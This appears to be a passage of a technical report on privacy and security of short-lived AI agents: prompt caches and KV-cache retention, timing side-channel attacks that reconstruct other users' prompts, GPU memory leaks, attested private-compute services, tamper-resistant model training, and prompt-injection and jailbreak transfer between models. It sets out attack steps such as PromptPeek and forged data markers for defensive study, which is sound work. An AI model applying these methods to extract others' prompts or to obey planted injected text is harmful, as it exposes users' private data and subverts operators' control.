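NIST has guidance on workload identity but no finished standard for agents yet. Li and colleagues describe how its Special Publication 800-207A extends zero trust to cloud applications, putting more emphasis on workload identity and access control between services. In 2026 NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence began a project on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, which Kurtz and Krawiecka take as a sign that official US standards are coming.

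Companies have moved faster. OpenAI tells security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), which introduces a framework published in May, calls for cryptographic identities, permissions limited to each task and protection against memory poisoning. The framework has three tiers for organisations that differ in maturity and risk tolerance.

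Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* lists identity requirements for three tiers. The lowest tier requires cryptographic identities and short-lived tokens. The middle tier adds managed certificates and connections in which both sides prove their identity, and the highest adds attestation and identities held in security hardware. An organisation on the lowest tier could therefore give a short-lived token to an agent without checking what code the agent is running.

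The lowest tier also replaces static credentials with short-lived ones that refresh automatically, according to Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Enforcing Anthropic’s Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework*. But automatic refresh can recreate a standing credential. If a program in the sandbox can trigger the refresh, so can an intruder, who then has access for as long as they keep requesting new credentials. The tokens that Azure's agent saved to its disk worked this way. The refresh should happen outside the sandbox, and the control plane should stop it when the instance ends.

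## Can a model server forget each request?

Deleting the shop's microVM at 2:17 doesn't delete the log lines its agent sent to the model server, which keeps running. If one of those lines contained a customer's password-reset link, a copy could remain on the server for hours.

In principle, the control plane could destroy the model server after every request, but large models take too long to reload. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model with 175 billion parameters, whose weights take up 346 GB spread over eight graphics processors (GPUs). At 10 GB a second, loading them would take about 35 seconds. If the shop's agent called the model 40 times, loading would add 23 minutes to a 17-minute task.

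A model server processes many users' requests at once, so destroying it when one request ended would cut off the others. Providers therefore keep the server running with the weights loaded. Answering a request doesn't change the weights, so the privacy problem is the working state that each request adds. Providers try to make that state short-lived.

### Where one prompt can end up

The agent's request first reaches a gateway, which checks its access token and may write the prompt to a log. The model server then splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and copies them to the GPU. The model computes a set of numbers for each token and stores them in the KV cache. After the server replies, copies of the prompt may remain in several places.

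| Place | Why the prompt is there | What usually removes it |
|---|---|---|
| GPU working memory | The model is processing it | Later work overwrites it |
| KV cache | The model needs it to continue the reply | The request ends and another request takes the space |
| Shared prefix cache | A later prompt may begin with the same text | A time limit, or a shortage of memory |
| Main memory or local storage | The GPU has run out of memory | A time limit, or later data |
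| Request logs | Operators use them for debugging, billing and detecting abuse | The operator's retention policy, subject to any legal duty to keep records |
| Crash dump | The server failed, and the operating system saved its memory to a file | Someone deletes the file |

An attacker who gets a copy of the KV cache may be able to reconstruct the prompt, even though the cache holds numbers instead of words. A crash dump can be worse, since it may contain the prompts of everyone whose requests the server was handling when it failed.

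Data can also leave the GPU during normal operation. When GPU memory runs out, vLLM, the open-source model server that Kwon and colleagues built, can either copy a request's KV cache to main memory or discard it and recompute it later. Discarding it leaves fewer copies. If the server spans several machines, parts of the KV cache may travel between them, and vLLM's *Security* warns that this traffic is unencrypted by default.

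OpenAI now keeps cached prompts longer than it did when it launched prompt caching in 2024. At launch, it said that it usually cleared caches after five to ten minutes without use, and always within an hour of the last use. In *Prompt Caching 101*, Jaiswal (2024) said that because caching stored no data, it was also suitable for customers with zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider agrees not to store their prompts.

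For GPT-5.5 and later models, OpenAI's library documentation lists only one retention setting, which keeps cached text for up to 24 hours. On older models that offer both settings, customers with zero data retention still get memory-only caching by default. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, says the 24-hour setting moves the KV cache to "GPU-local storage" when memory fills up. Caching is on by default for supported OpenAI models, so an operator who deletes an agent after seventeen minutes may leave its prompts in a cache for a day.

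### Does PagedAttention isolate requests?

Liu and colleagues' survey classes PagedAttention as a stateless technique. They write that it ensures "complete isolation between requests" and reclaims memory when each request ends, which eliminates persistent shared state.

Kwon and colleagues designed PagedAttention to save memory. Earlier servers reserved one continuous block of GPU memory for each request, large enough for the longest possible reply. In the team's tests, as little as 20.4% of the KV-cache memory in those servers held useful data.

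PagedAttention divides the KV cache into small blocks, each holding the results for a fixed number of tokens. Each request has a block table that lists its blocks. The server adds a block only when the previous one is full. While producing a reply, the model reads only the blocks in that request's table.

This partly separates requests, much as an operating system gives each program its own view of memory. But all the blocks belong to the same running server, so an attacker who takes over that server can read any of them.

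Block tables also make sharing easy, because if two requests begin with the same text, both tables can point to the same block. The server counts how many requests are using the block and copies it if one of them needs to change it, so one request can't overwrite another's text. Kwon and colleagues used this sharing to produce several replies to one prompt and to reuse standard instructions that a provider had stored in advance.

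vLLM now extends sharing to any prompt, as vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains. For each full block, the server computes a hash, a short fingerprint of its contents. If H is the hash function, then:

h₀ = H(tokens in block 0)

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, tokens in block j)

Each hash includes the one before it, so two blocks match only if everything before them matches too. When a prompt arrives, the server looks up its hashes and reuses the longest matching opening. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) points out that these hashes depend only on the text, not on who sent it. The server can therefore reuse work from one customer's prompt for another's.

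When a request ends, vLLM marks the request's blocks as free but leaves them in the cache. In the documentation's example, a new request reuses three blocks from a finished request. When the server needs the space, it removes a block's hash so that later requests can't find the block. The documentation describes no step that erases the block's contents, which presumably remain until new data overwrites them.

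Liu and colleagues' claim is therefore partly right about the basic technique, which keeps requests from overwriting each other and frees each request's memory for reuse. But PagedAttention also allows sharing, and with prefix caching on, the server keeps shared state after a request ends.

Images can cause a more direct leak. To save time, a vLLM customer can give an image an ID, and the server then looks the image up in its cache by ID instead of by contents. The vLLM project warns that if a second customer sends a different image with the same ID, the server discards that image and answers from the first customer's. An attacker who guesses an ID could then ask questions about someone else's image, so the project tells customers to use random IDs.

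The operator can prevent sharing between customers by adding a salt, a secret random value that the server mixes into the first block's hash. Each hash depends on the one before it, so the salt changes all of them, and only requests with the same salt can share blocks. If the shop ran its own vLLM server, it could create a new salt for each agent and discard it at 2:17. The agent's blocks might remain in memory for a while, but no later request could match them.

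vLLM doesn't use a salt unless the request includes one. It also has a command that empties the whole prefix cache, but only in a development mode that operators should never turn on in production.

### Discovering other people's prompts through timing

A shared prefix cache can reveal that someone sent a particular text, even though it doesn't show that text to other customers. The server responds faster when it can reuse cached work, so an attacker can send a guessed prompt and time the response. A fast response suggests that another customer recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

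Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. In the main test, one account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and a second account sent a prompt that shared the first 95% of it. They compared 250 response times for these second prompts with 250 for entirely new prompts. They reported caching only if the difference between the two sets had less than about a one in 100 million chance of being that large without caching.

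Researchers found caching at eight providers. Seven of these, including OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, shared a cache between unrelated customers on at least one model. For OpenAI, this was a model that converts text into numbers for search. Its chat model shared cached prompts only within an organisation, as its documentation said. Anthropic also shared them only within an organisation.

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024. At least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or updating their documentation, and OpenAI fixed its search model before the paper came out.

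The audit shows that an attacker could have tested for a known text, but Gu and colleagues couldn't find a practical way to recover an unknown one. An attacker guessing a prompt one token at a time must detect a single additional cached token, and one mistake ruins every later guess. Repeating a measurement is also difficult, because the first attempt caches the guessed text.

#### Reconstructing whole prompts

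In *I Know What You Asked*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recovered unknown prompts, but on their own test server. They ran Llama2-13B, a fairly small model, on one GPU with SGLang, another open-source model server. Their attack, PromptPeek, exploits a scheduling rule that first serves the request with the longest cached opening.

The attacker uses a second language model to suggest likely next tokens and sends each suggestion as a request, surrounded by dummy requests. The request that matches the cached prompt moves ahead in the queue, so its reply arrives early. The attacker adds the matching token to the recovered text and repeats.

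Wu and colleagues report a 95% success rate for attackers who know nothing about the prompt beforehand, but this includes partial recoveries. PromptPeek fully recovered 1,075 of 1,333 prompts (81%) across three datasets. It fully recovered only 56 of 180 prompts (31%) from an online marketplace, where the prompts had irregular wording and typing errors.

An attacker who knows the template around someone's private details needs to guess much less. In one example, PromptPeek recovered a person's sex, age, weight and height from a fitness prompt with 60 requests. That was an easy case. Details in the marketplace prompts took an average of 3,115 requests, not counting dummy requests. In these tests, only one other person was using the server.

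A separate test measured how traffic affects the attack. Each simulated user sent a prompt about every four and a half minutes. With up to 200 users, the attacker recovered nearly the whole prompt. Above that number, the average recovered text was much shorter because new requests filled the GPU's memory and pushed old prompts out before the attacker could finish. This is direct evidence that keeping a prompt in memory for less time can protect it, but here that time depended on how busy the server was, so an attacker could wait until traffic was low.

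A fixed time limit is more dependable, but how much it helps depends on how often the attacker checks. Suppose the attacker tests for one known text at a random moment in the 24 hours after someone sends it. The test will find the text if the cache keeps it for the full 24 hours, but has a 0.7% chance of finding it if the cache keeps it for ten minutes. The attacker could improve the odds by testing again each time the copy left by their last test expired, which would take roughly 140 tests a day.

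#### What providers have changed

Commercial providers now generally limit cache sharing to one organisation, workspace or account, according to Sun and Xiao's *Where the Savings Go* (2026). vLLM added salts but left sharing on by default. The official vulnerability record, MITRE's *vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* (2025), rates the timing leak as low severity, at 2.6 out of 10. Yet vLLM's security guide cites research in which timing distinguished cached from uncached text almost perfectly when the match was only eight tokens long. An attacker still has to guess the right text and share a server with the victim.

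Limiting sharing to one account protects users only if each has a separate account. Suppose the shop sells its agent to 500 other shops but sends all their requests through one account. The provider sees a single customer, so one shop could test for another's prompts. Sun and Xiao report seeing companies that resell model access merge their clients' identities in this way. They recommend a separate salt for each group of users who trust one another, set by whichever company knows who belongs to each group.

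Several researchers have proposed keeping a shared cache and hiding its effect on timing. Gu and colleagues, for example, suggest delaying fast responses so that they look like slow ones. Sun and Xiao show that this fails, because when a request reuses cached work, every request waiting behind it also speeds up.

A model server works in steps, and each step processes a limited number of tokens from the front of the queue. If the attacker's guess is in the cache, the server skips most of the work for it and gets to the requests behind it sooner. In one test, a match of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. The attacker can therefore test a guess without using the response to it, by sending short requests before and after the guess and counting how many steps they take.

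Sun and Xiao replayed real traffic on a test server at up to half its capacity. They measured the attack's advantage, which is the chance that the attacker guesses "cached" when the text is cached minus the chance of the same guess when it isn't. Random guessing has an advantage of 0 and a perfect attack has an advantage of 1. For texts of at least 256 tokens, the advantage was at least 0.98 with a single guess. To reduce it to 0.1 on an idle server, random delays had to average between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per response, depending on the length of the match and the attacker's method.

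They also prove that this is a general limit. Any noticeable benefit a customer gets from text that other customers have cached reveals something about that text. A provider can eliminate the leak and still save computing work, but then customers don't get faster responses.

Sun and Xiao didn't test any commercial service, and their attack only confirms a text that the attacker can already guess. This still matters for texts such as standard medical forms, where only a few answers are unknown. The more reliable defence is to give each user a separate cache, although this slows responses. In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported that separate caches increased the wait before a reply began by 8.3% to 38.9% on one 70-billion-parameter model.

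### Data left in GPU memory

A salt prevents other customers from matching a cached block, but it doesn't erase the block. Whether anyone else can read it depends on what the GPU does with old data.

In January 2024 Sorensen and Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits described a flaw they called LeftoverLocals. GPUs have a small, fast area of memory that programs use for temporary results. Some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination didn't clear this area when one program finished and another started, so the second program could read what the first had left behind. On one AMD GPU, a single question to a model with 7 billion parameters leaked about 181 MB, enough to reconstruct the model's reply accurately.

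The attacker had to run code on the same GPU, which an ordinary customer of a commercial model service can't do. The researchers did not find the flaw in Nvidia's GPUs, which most large providers used. Apple fixed the flaw in its newer chips, and AMD planned a protective mode that administrators would have to turn on.

Clearing GPU memory between programs doesn't help with requests inside one model server. vLLM sets aside its KV-cache blocks when it starts and reuses them for as long as it runs, which may be months. The same program is running the whole time, so the clearing doesn't happen between requests. To erase each prompt when its request ended, the model server would have to overwrite the blocks itself. It would also have to give up the prefix cache for that prompt, because it can't reuse what it has erased.

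### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple designed a whole service around deleting each request. Its Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, runs AI models for iPhones and other Apple devices when a task is too large for the device itself. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes how it handles a request:

1. The device obtains the public keys of several servers, along with attestations of the software they are running. It accepts only servers whose software appears in a public log.
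2. The device encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. The request passes through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address from Apple.
3. One of the servers decrypts the request, runs the model and returns an encrypted reply. It then deletes the data associated with the request.
4. From time to time, the server also replaces the memory areas that its programs have used for personal data, in case the normal deletion missed something.
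5. Each time the server restarts, a separate security processor creates a new random key for the server's data disk. It never saves the old key, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.

The last step works even if the server crashes before it can delete a file. The file may still be on the disk, but nobody has the key. But this protection begins only when the server restarts. Until then, the user depends on Apple's software to delete each request properly.

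Apple also removed the usual ways for staff to see that data. The servers have no remote login for administrators, even during a failure, and no general-purpose logging. Only log entries and measurements that Apple has defined and reviewed in advance can leave the server. This keeps prompts out of two places where they often remain, debug logs and engineers' copies, but it also gives engineers less information for diagnosing failures.

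The public log lets outsiders check these promises. Apple commits to publishing the image of every software version it uses, and removing an entry from the log leaves evidence. Researchers can therefore look for code that stores prompts, and a device will refuse to send data to a server running unlisted software. In October 2024, Apple released tools for running the server software on a Mac, published the source code for some parts, and offered up to $1 million to researchers who demonstrate the most serious attacks.

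Users still have to trust Apple's chips and the process that certifies them. An attacker who took over a running server could read the requests that arrived there. To limit the damage, Apple keeps the user's identity out of the information used to route requests, so the attacker can't easily direct a particular person's requests to a compromised server.

#### Google and Meta

Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing, both announced in 2025, have similar designs. Devices check the server's attestation before sending an encrypted request, and a relay hides the user's address. Google runs its Gemini models on its own AI chips inside a protected environment. Meta's system, which can summarise WhatsApp messages, uses confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the server's owner can't read it.

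Google had the security firm NCC Group examine its system in 2025. The firm found a timing leak in the relay that could identify users under some conditions, though Google considered the risk low because so many people use the service at once. The firm also found three flaws in the attestation software that could let an attacker disrupt the service.

The hardware behind many confidential virtual machines has a more basic problem. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read signals between a processor and its memory. On Intel systems they extracted secret attestation keys, and on AMD systems they recovered signing keys from software running in a protected virtual machine. An attacker with a stolen attestation key could run a server that saves every prompt and make it appear to run the approved software. The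 attack requires physical access to the machine, so the threat comes mainly from people who work in the data centre or can get into it.

### How often does deletion fail?

Apple, Google and Meta explain how their systems should delete data, but they haven't published figures on how often deletion fails. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides such figures for a much smaller system. The system is an app that lets employees ask a company's own language model about documents. When a session ends, the app should delete the files, the conversation and the KV cache.

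Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 76.75%, based on four tests.

| Test | Failures | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting files on the user's computer | 3 of 30 | 90% |
| Deleting data on the server | 4 of 30 | 87% |
| Preventing screen capture | Not counted | 50% |
| Starting deletion on time | 2 of 10 | 80% |

The average gives each test equal weight, although the tests measure different things and one has a third as many trials as each of the two largest. For the screen-capture figure, Zhang and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, that half of what appeared on screen could be captured. That figure is unrelated to whether the server deleted anything. The other three tests had nine failures in 70 attempts, a success rate of 87%, but those failures include both late deletions and missing ones.

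The paper also reports a "burn failure rate" of 23.25%, defined as the share of questions that get the model to reveal deleted material. But that figure is 100% minus the 76.75% average, so it wasn't measured by asking the model questions.

The separate results are more useful, though the samples are small. Three failures in 30 attempts are consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 27%. The tests were also meant to imitate crashes and lost connections, so the rate in everyday use could be much lower.

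No attacker was needed for the failures they describe:

- On the user's computer, the app deletes files one after another. If it crashes partway through, the remaining files stay on the disk.
- The app sends its deletion request to the server only once. Two requests failed because of network problems.
- Two deletions on the server failed, one because the server program crashed and the other because another program had locked the file.
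- A large upload delayed one deletion timer, and the computer's low-power mode delayed another.

Better engineering could prevent most of these failures. The server could keep its own timer and delete the data unless the app asks for more time, so it would still delete the data if the connection were lost. It could also check for leftover files each time it starts. Encrypting the files with a key held only in memory would help further, because a crash would normally destroy the key.

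Deletion also has to cover every copy, including copies in logs, which remain after the KV cache is emptied. In a related test of shared logs, 2 of the 20 log entries visible to one department contained leaked data.

#### A key that doesn't expire

Zhang and colleagues propose a different method for public chatbots, where a company can't control what the provider keeps. The user encrypts a document with a key that is supposed to stop working after a set time. The formula for the key is:

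K = H(seed ‖ time window ‖ session ID)

The seed is a secret random value, and ‖ means the values are joined. Zhang and colleagues say that nobody can recompute the key once the time window has passed, so any copy the provider has kept becomes unreadable.

A key made by hashing a seed, a session ID and a time window doesn't expire when the window ends. A hash function always gives the same result for the same input, so anyone who has the seed and the session ID can enter the window "14:00 to 14:30" a year later and get the same key. The key expires only if the user destroys every copy of the seed, or if a trusted service holds the seed and stops using it after 14:30.

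Destroying the seed still wouldn't solve the main problem, because a public chatbot has to read a document to summarise it. It can't read the encrypted version, so the user has to decrypt the document before sending it. The provider then receives ordinary text, which can end up in its KV cache, logs and crash dumps. Destroying the key later doesn't affect those copies, because they were never encrypted with it.

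## Can the model itself be made to expire?

At 2:17 the control plane deletes the shop's agent, but the weights on the model server stay in use for months. Anyone who steals a copy of them can easily keep using it, because it works without the shop's credentials or network.

Researchers have proposed three ways to limit the damage: training a model to resist conversion to a harmful use, replacing the model often so that attacks tuned to the old one stop working, and encrypting the weights so that a server needs a leased key to use them. Only the leased key has an expiry date.

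### Training a model to resist misuse

Fine-tuning is a short round of extra training that adapts an existing model to a new task. It costs far less than building a model from nothing, and that is as true for a government that wants to identify dissidents as for a hospital. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, tried to take this saving away from harmful uses only. They measure what an attacker gains from having the weights:

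gain = best score after fine-tuning the released model on n examples − best score after training a blank model on the same n examples

"Best" means the best result from all the training settings the attacker has the resources to try. If the gain on the harmful task is zero or less, starting from the existing model gives the attacker no advantage over training from scratch.

Their training method, meta-learned adversarial censoring, has two loops:

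- The inner loop imitates an attack. It makes a temporary copy of the model and fine-tunes the copy on the harmful task for K steps.
- The outer loop makes that attack fail. It measures the copy's error on the harmful task after each step, then adjusts the original model so that the next copy will learn the task less well. It also trains the original on the task the model is meant to do.

The outer loop minimises this quantity:

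error on the desired task − average error on the harmful task over the K steps

Because of the minus sign, training favours weights that perform poorly on the harmful task even after fine-tuning for it. On a yes-or-no task this could backfire, because a model that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right. The method therefore corrects any such flips in the copy's answers before measuring its error.

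Henderson and colleagues tested this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies. They wanted the model to identify each person's profession but not their gender. They replaced the pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even a blank model could learn to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples.

They then attacked the blocked model with 50 combinations of fine-tuning settings and repeated the search six times. The model learned to identify gender about as poorly as a blank one, however much data they gave it. Imitating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to resist attacks of up to 1,000 steps. An older method without the inner loop had no visible effect. The blocked model also learned to identify professions from fewer examples than ordinary BERT-tiny, though its training had included that task, which gave it an advantage.

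The experiment covers one tiny model and one blocked task. The developer has to know the harmful task in advance and have data for it. An attacker with plenty of data may not need the pretrained model. An attacker who resets part of the network may escape the block, though the reset also erases some of what the model had learned.

#### No timer

Nothing in Henderson and colleagues' method for making self-destructing models involves time, although Liu and colleagues write in their survey that such models contain "algorithmic time locks". The training has no clock, expiry date or count of uses, and the finished weights would respond to fine-tuning in the same way ten years later.

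The method does not destroy an instance either. If harmful fine-tuning produces a bad copy, the attacker still has the original file and can try again with different settings. The survey also describes compromised instances as losing their value to an attacker without outside intervention. That would not happen to the shop's hijacked agent, because prompt injection changes the model's context, not its weights.

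#### Later attempts

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents SEAM, a method that makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. Training normally moves the weights in whichever direction reduces the error fastest. SEAM arranges the weights so that this direction for harmful examples is roughly opposite to the one for ordinary examples. Each step towards harmful answers then makes the model worse at ordinary tasks.

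SEAM lowered a 7-billion-parameter Llama model's performance on general tests by less than one percentage point. After the most aggressive harmful fine-tuning, the model's average score fell from about 51% to below 30%, which is close to what guessing would achieve on some of the tests.

Gentler attacks are harder to stop. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model then scores above 10% for harmfulness and above 30% on general tests. When they gently fine-tuned SEAM on kinds of harmful material that its training had not covered, it scored 11.7% for harmfulness and 49.7% on general tests, so the attack narrowly succeeded by their definition. An undefended model scored 27.1% for harmfulness after the same attack. They leave very large models, and attacks designed to preserve the model's abilities, to future research.

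Defences of this kind have done badly in independent testing. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. For each attack, they searched for the settings that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%. Every model reached at least 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

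Five of the 21 were versions of one Llama model with added defences. One defence, TAR, adapts Henderson and colleagues' approach to large language models. It lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but even before any attack the defended model scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues found that SDD, a method with much the same aim as SEAM, made almost no difference on two models. They did not test SEAM. Some defences helped against a deliberately weakened attack, so they may deter a casual attacker.

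An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) describes attacks that draw out harmful knowledge the model already has, and concludes that current safeguards leave that knowledge in place. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data avoids this problem because the model never learns it. This makes a stolen model less dangerous but doesn't make it expire. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) seem to have withstood more fine-tuning than earlier researchers had tried on their own defences.

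### Replacing the model before the attack is ready

An attacker without the weights can still search for inputs that a model handles badly, such as malware that a detector classifies as harmless or planted text that an agent follows. This search can take many attempts, and if the operator replaces the model before the attacker finishes, some of that work may be wasted.

How much is wasted depends on transferability, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool others. Models trained for the same job on similar data often share weaknesses. An attacker can therefore build substitute models, find an input that fools them, and use it against a model whose internals they have never seen.

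#### Tests on malware detectors

*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) tests four defences that keep changing the model used to detect malware. One regenerates its models after a set number of queries, and another chooses from a varied group of models according to a calculated strategy.

In the main test, the attacker could see only the verdicts, "benign" or "malicious". The attack had four steps:

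1. Submit up to about 1,500 programs to the detector and record its verdicts.
2. Use the verdicts to train four substitutes of different types, including a neural network and a decision tree.
3. Alter a malicious program's features, such as the system functions it calls, until at least three of the substitutes rate it benign. Allow only changes that should leave the program working.
4. Submit the altered program to the real detector.

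| Programs | Average evasion, all attack methods | Highest evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Android (DREBIN) | 56% | 96.3% |
| Android (AndroZoo) | 50.3% | 96.1% |
| Windows (SLEIPNIR) | 12.9% | 42.3% |

The Windows figures are lower because the attacker could add features to those programs but not remove any. The percentages leave out altered programs that failed against the substitutes, so they overstate the chance that a given piece of malware gets through. Still, most of the changing defences did no better than a single model trained to resist such attacks.

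The exception was StratDef, which chooses models that differ from one another so that fewer attacks transfer between them. On AndroZoo, Rashid and Such's best method evaded it less than 1% of the time. Variety among the models seems to matter more than changing them.

Retraining a model with the same design adds little variety. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) examines replacing a detector with one trained from a different random starting point. Attacks still transferred, and an attacker who trained several substitutes did almost as well as one who attacked the target directly.

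#### Tests on language models

How often attacks transfer between language models varies widely. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found that, on average, 82.5% of the prompt injections that hijacked an agent running GPT-5 also worked on other models, compared with 39.1% of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1, a less robust model. An attacker can therefore prepare an attack on the most robust model available and expect it to work on weaker ones.

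*CounterSteer* (2026) reports a much lower transfer rate for injections that human teams had tuned to particular models. When a team sent a successful attack unchanged to a second model with the same defence, it worked in 44 of 307 cases (14.3%). Tuning may explain much of the difference, since the web-agent attacks used general methods of persuasion. However, forged message formatting, which makes planted text look like part of the conversation, did carry over between two unrelated models.

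The choice of replacement model also affects how many jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) carry over from the old one. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 20 open-weight models and found that those that processed text in similar ways were always vulnerable to many of the same jailbreaks. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), switching to a different base model reduced carry-over the most. Changing the training data as well reduced it by only another 2.2 percentage points. About 4.7% of the 3,212 prompts worked reliably on every model. An operator who wants an attacker's existing jailbreaks to stop working is therefore probably better off switching to an unrelated model than to the next version of the same one.

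Suppose an operator picks at random from m models for each task, and an attack always works on the one it was tuned for and carries over to each of the others with probability t. Its chance of success on one task is:

1/m + (1 − 1/m) × t

With five models, that is 31% if t is 14.3% and 86% if t is 82.5%. Adding more models cannot bring it below t.

#### More models, more chances

Random selection also gives a patient attacker more chances. Suppose the shop picks one of five models at random for each agent, and the planted log line works on only one of the models. Each agent has a 20% chance of being vulnerable, but the chance that at least one of ten agents is vulnerable is 89%. If the shop had picked one model at random and kept it, that chance would have stayed at 20%. On average, the same number of agents follow the line either way, but an attacker may need only one. However, a fixed model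 gives an attacker who can observe the results time to keep rewriting the line until it works.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If a randomised classifier labels an attacker's image correctly with probability p on each attempt, an attacker who submits the image N times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − p^N. At p = 95%, 20 attempts give the attacker a 64% chance. A deterministic classifier would give the same answer all 20 times.

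Lucas and colleagues argue that randomness is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a robust defence. It is not sufficient because attackers have broken randomised defences by building the same random changes into their attacks. To test whether it is necessary, they took three defences that add random noise to images and made the noise the same every time. Two remained about as robust. The third classified 67% of images correctly under attack, down from 88%, but alternating among three fixed noise patterns restored the original result. The case against randomness is weaker for that defence because a little variation helped.

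These tests used image classifiers and attackers who knew everything about them. Lucas and colleagues accept that randomness can hinder attackers who see only the outputs, as is usual for those attacking commercial language models. But randomness also makes defences hard to evaluate. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a strong attack reduced most fixed defences to nearly 0% robustness, while some randomised ones still appeared more than 60% robust, partly because randomness disrupted the search for attacks. Their true robustness could be much lower.

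#### Alternatives to rotation

Several models can also work on each request together instead of taking turns. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), one attack succeeded 73.8% of the time against the most vulnerable model, but only 19% to 27% of the time against committees of five to seven different models. The improvement over GPT-4 or Claude 3 would be smaller, because the attack succeeded 43% to 46% of the time against those models on their own. The operator also has to run every model in the committee.

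Changing the prompt around a model takes fewer resources than replacing the model. Some agents put markers before and after outside text so that the model treats it as data, not instructions. An attacker who knows the markers can forge the closing one and add commands after it. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) proposes choosing the markers at random from a fixed pool, and reports that this stopped over 98% of injections.

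A marker that leaks from a fixed pool will eventually be reused. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) creates new markers for each request, so a leaked one is useless afterwards. One of the paper's 16 attacks got the model to reveal a reusable marker 46.7% of the time, and the new scheme eliminated those leaks. The success rate of another attack, which disguised its words and claimed to be urgent, fell from 88% to 38%. A model can still obey text planted inside valid markers.

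### Weights that need a leased key

Neither retraining nor rotation stops someone from copying the weights. Ordinary file encryption protects them only in storage, because the server has to decrypt them to run the model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that anyone with enough control of the machine can then read them from its main memory or from the links between its chips.

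Confidential computing, which Meta uses for Private Processing, narrows that gap. The model runs in an enclave, a protected part of the processor and GPU. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends this as protection against attackers who have already broken into the servers. *Amulet* (2025), a design for running models on users' own devices, gives the basic steps for delivering the weights. With a lease added, the process would go like this:

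1. The developer encrypts the weights, distributes only the encrypted file and keeps the key in a separate key service.
2. The model server starts in an enclave and sends the key service its attestation.
3. The key service checks that the hardware is genuine and the software is an approved version. It then sends the key through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave.
4. The enclave decrypts the weights and starts answering requests.
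5. Before the lease ends, the enclave attests again and asks for a renewal.
6. If the key service refuses or doesn't reply, the enclave erases both the key and the decrypted weights.

When the lease expires, the enclave must erase the decrypted weights as well as the key. A running model no longer needs the key, so an enclave that erased only the key could keep answering requests for months. The lease therefore depends on approved software that obeys the time limit, and on a clock that the machine's owner can't slow down. The developer could instead limit the number of requests between renewals, which requires no clock.

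With this arrangement, a developer can let another company host a model for a fixed period. When the contract ends, the key service does not renew the lease and the server stops. Someone who steals the disk gets only the encrypted file. If the developer destroys every copy of the key, including those in enclaves and backups, that file becomes useless wherever it is.

#### Why a plaintext copy can't be recalled

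A lease has no effect on weights that someone has copied in plaintext. The weights are a list of numbers that any compatible program can load without contacting the developer, so no server can refuse access as it would with a revoked password. Changing the encryption key protects files encrypted with the new key, but not copies that are already decrypted.

Copying the weights is also quick. The 346 GB of weights in Kwon and colleagues' example would take less than five minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Meta shared its Llama model only with people who had agreed to its terms, but the weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, as Henderson and colleagues recount. Once other people had downloaded them, Meta had no way to delete their copies.

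An enclave therefore has to prevent the first plaintext copy from getting out, but its protection is limited. The weights stay in GPU memory as long as the server runs. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that serving software usually stores them in large continuous blocks and reads them in a predictable order, which helps anyone who gains access to that memory. It proposes scattering the weights around the memory in addition to using confidential computing.

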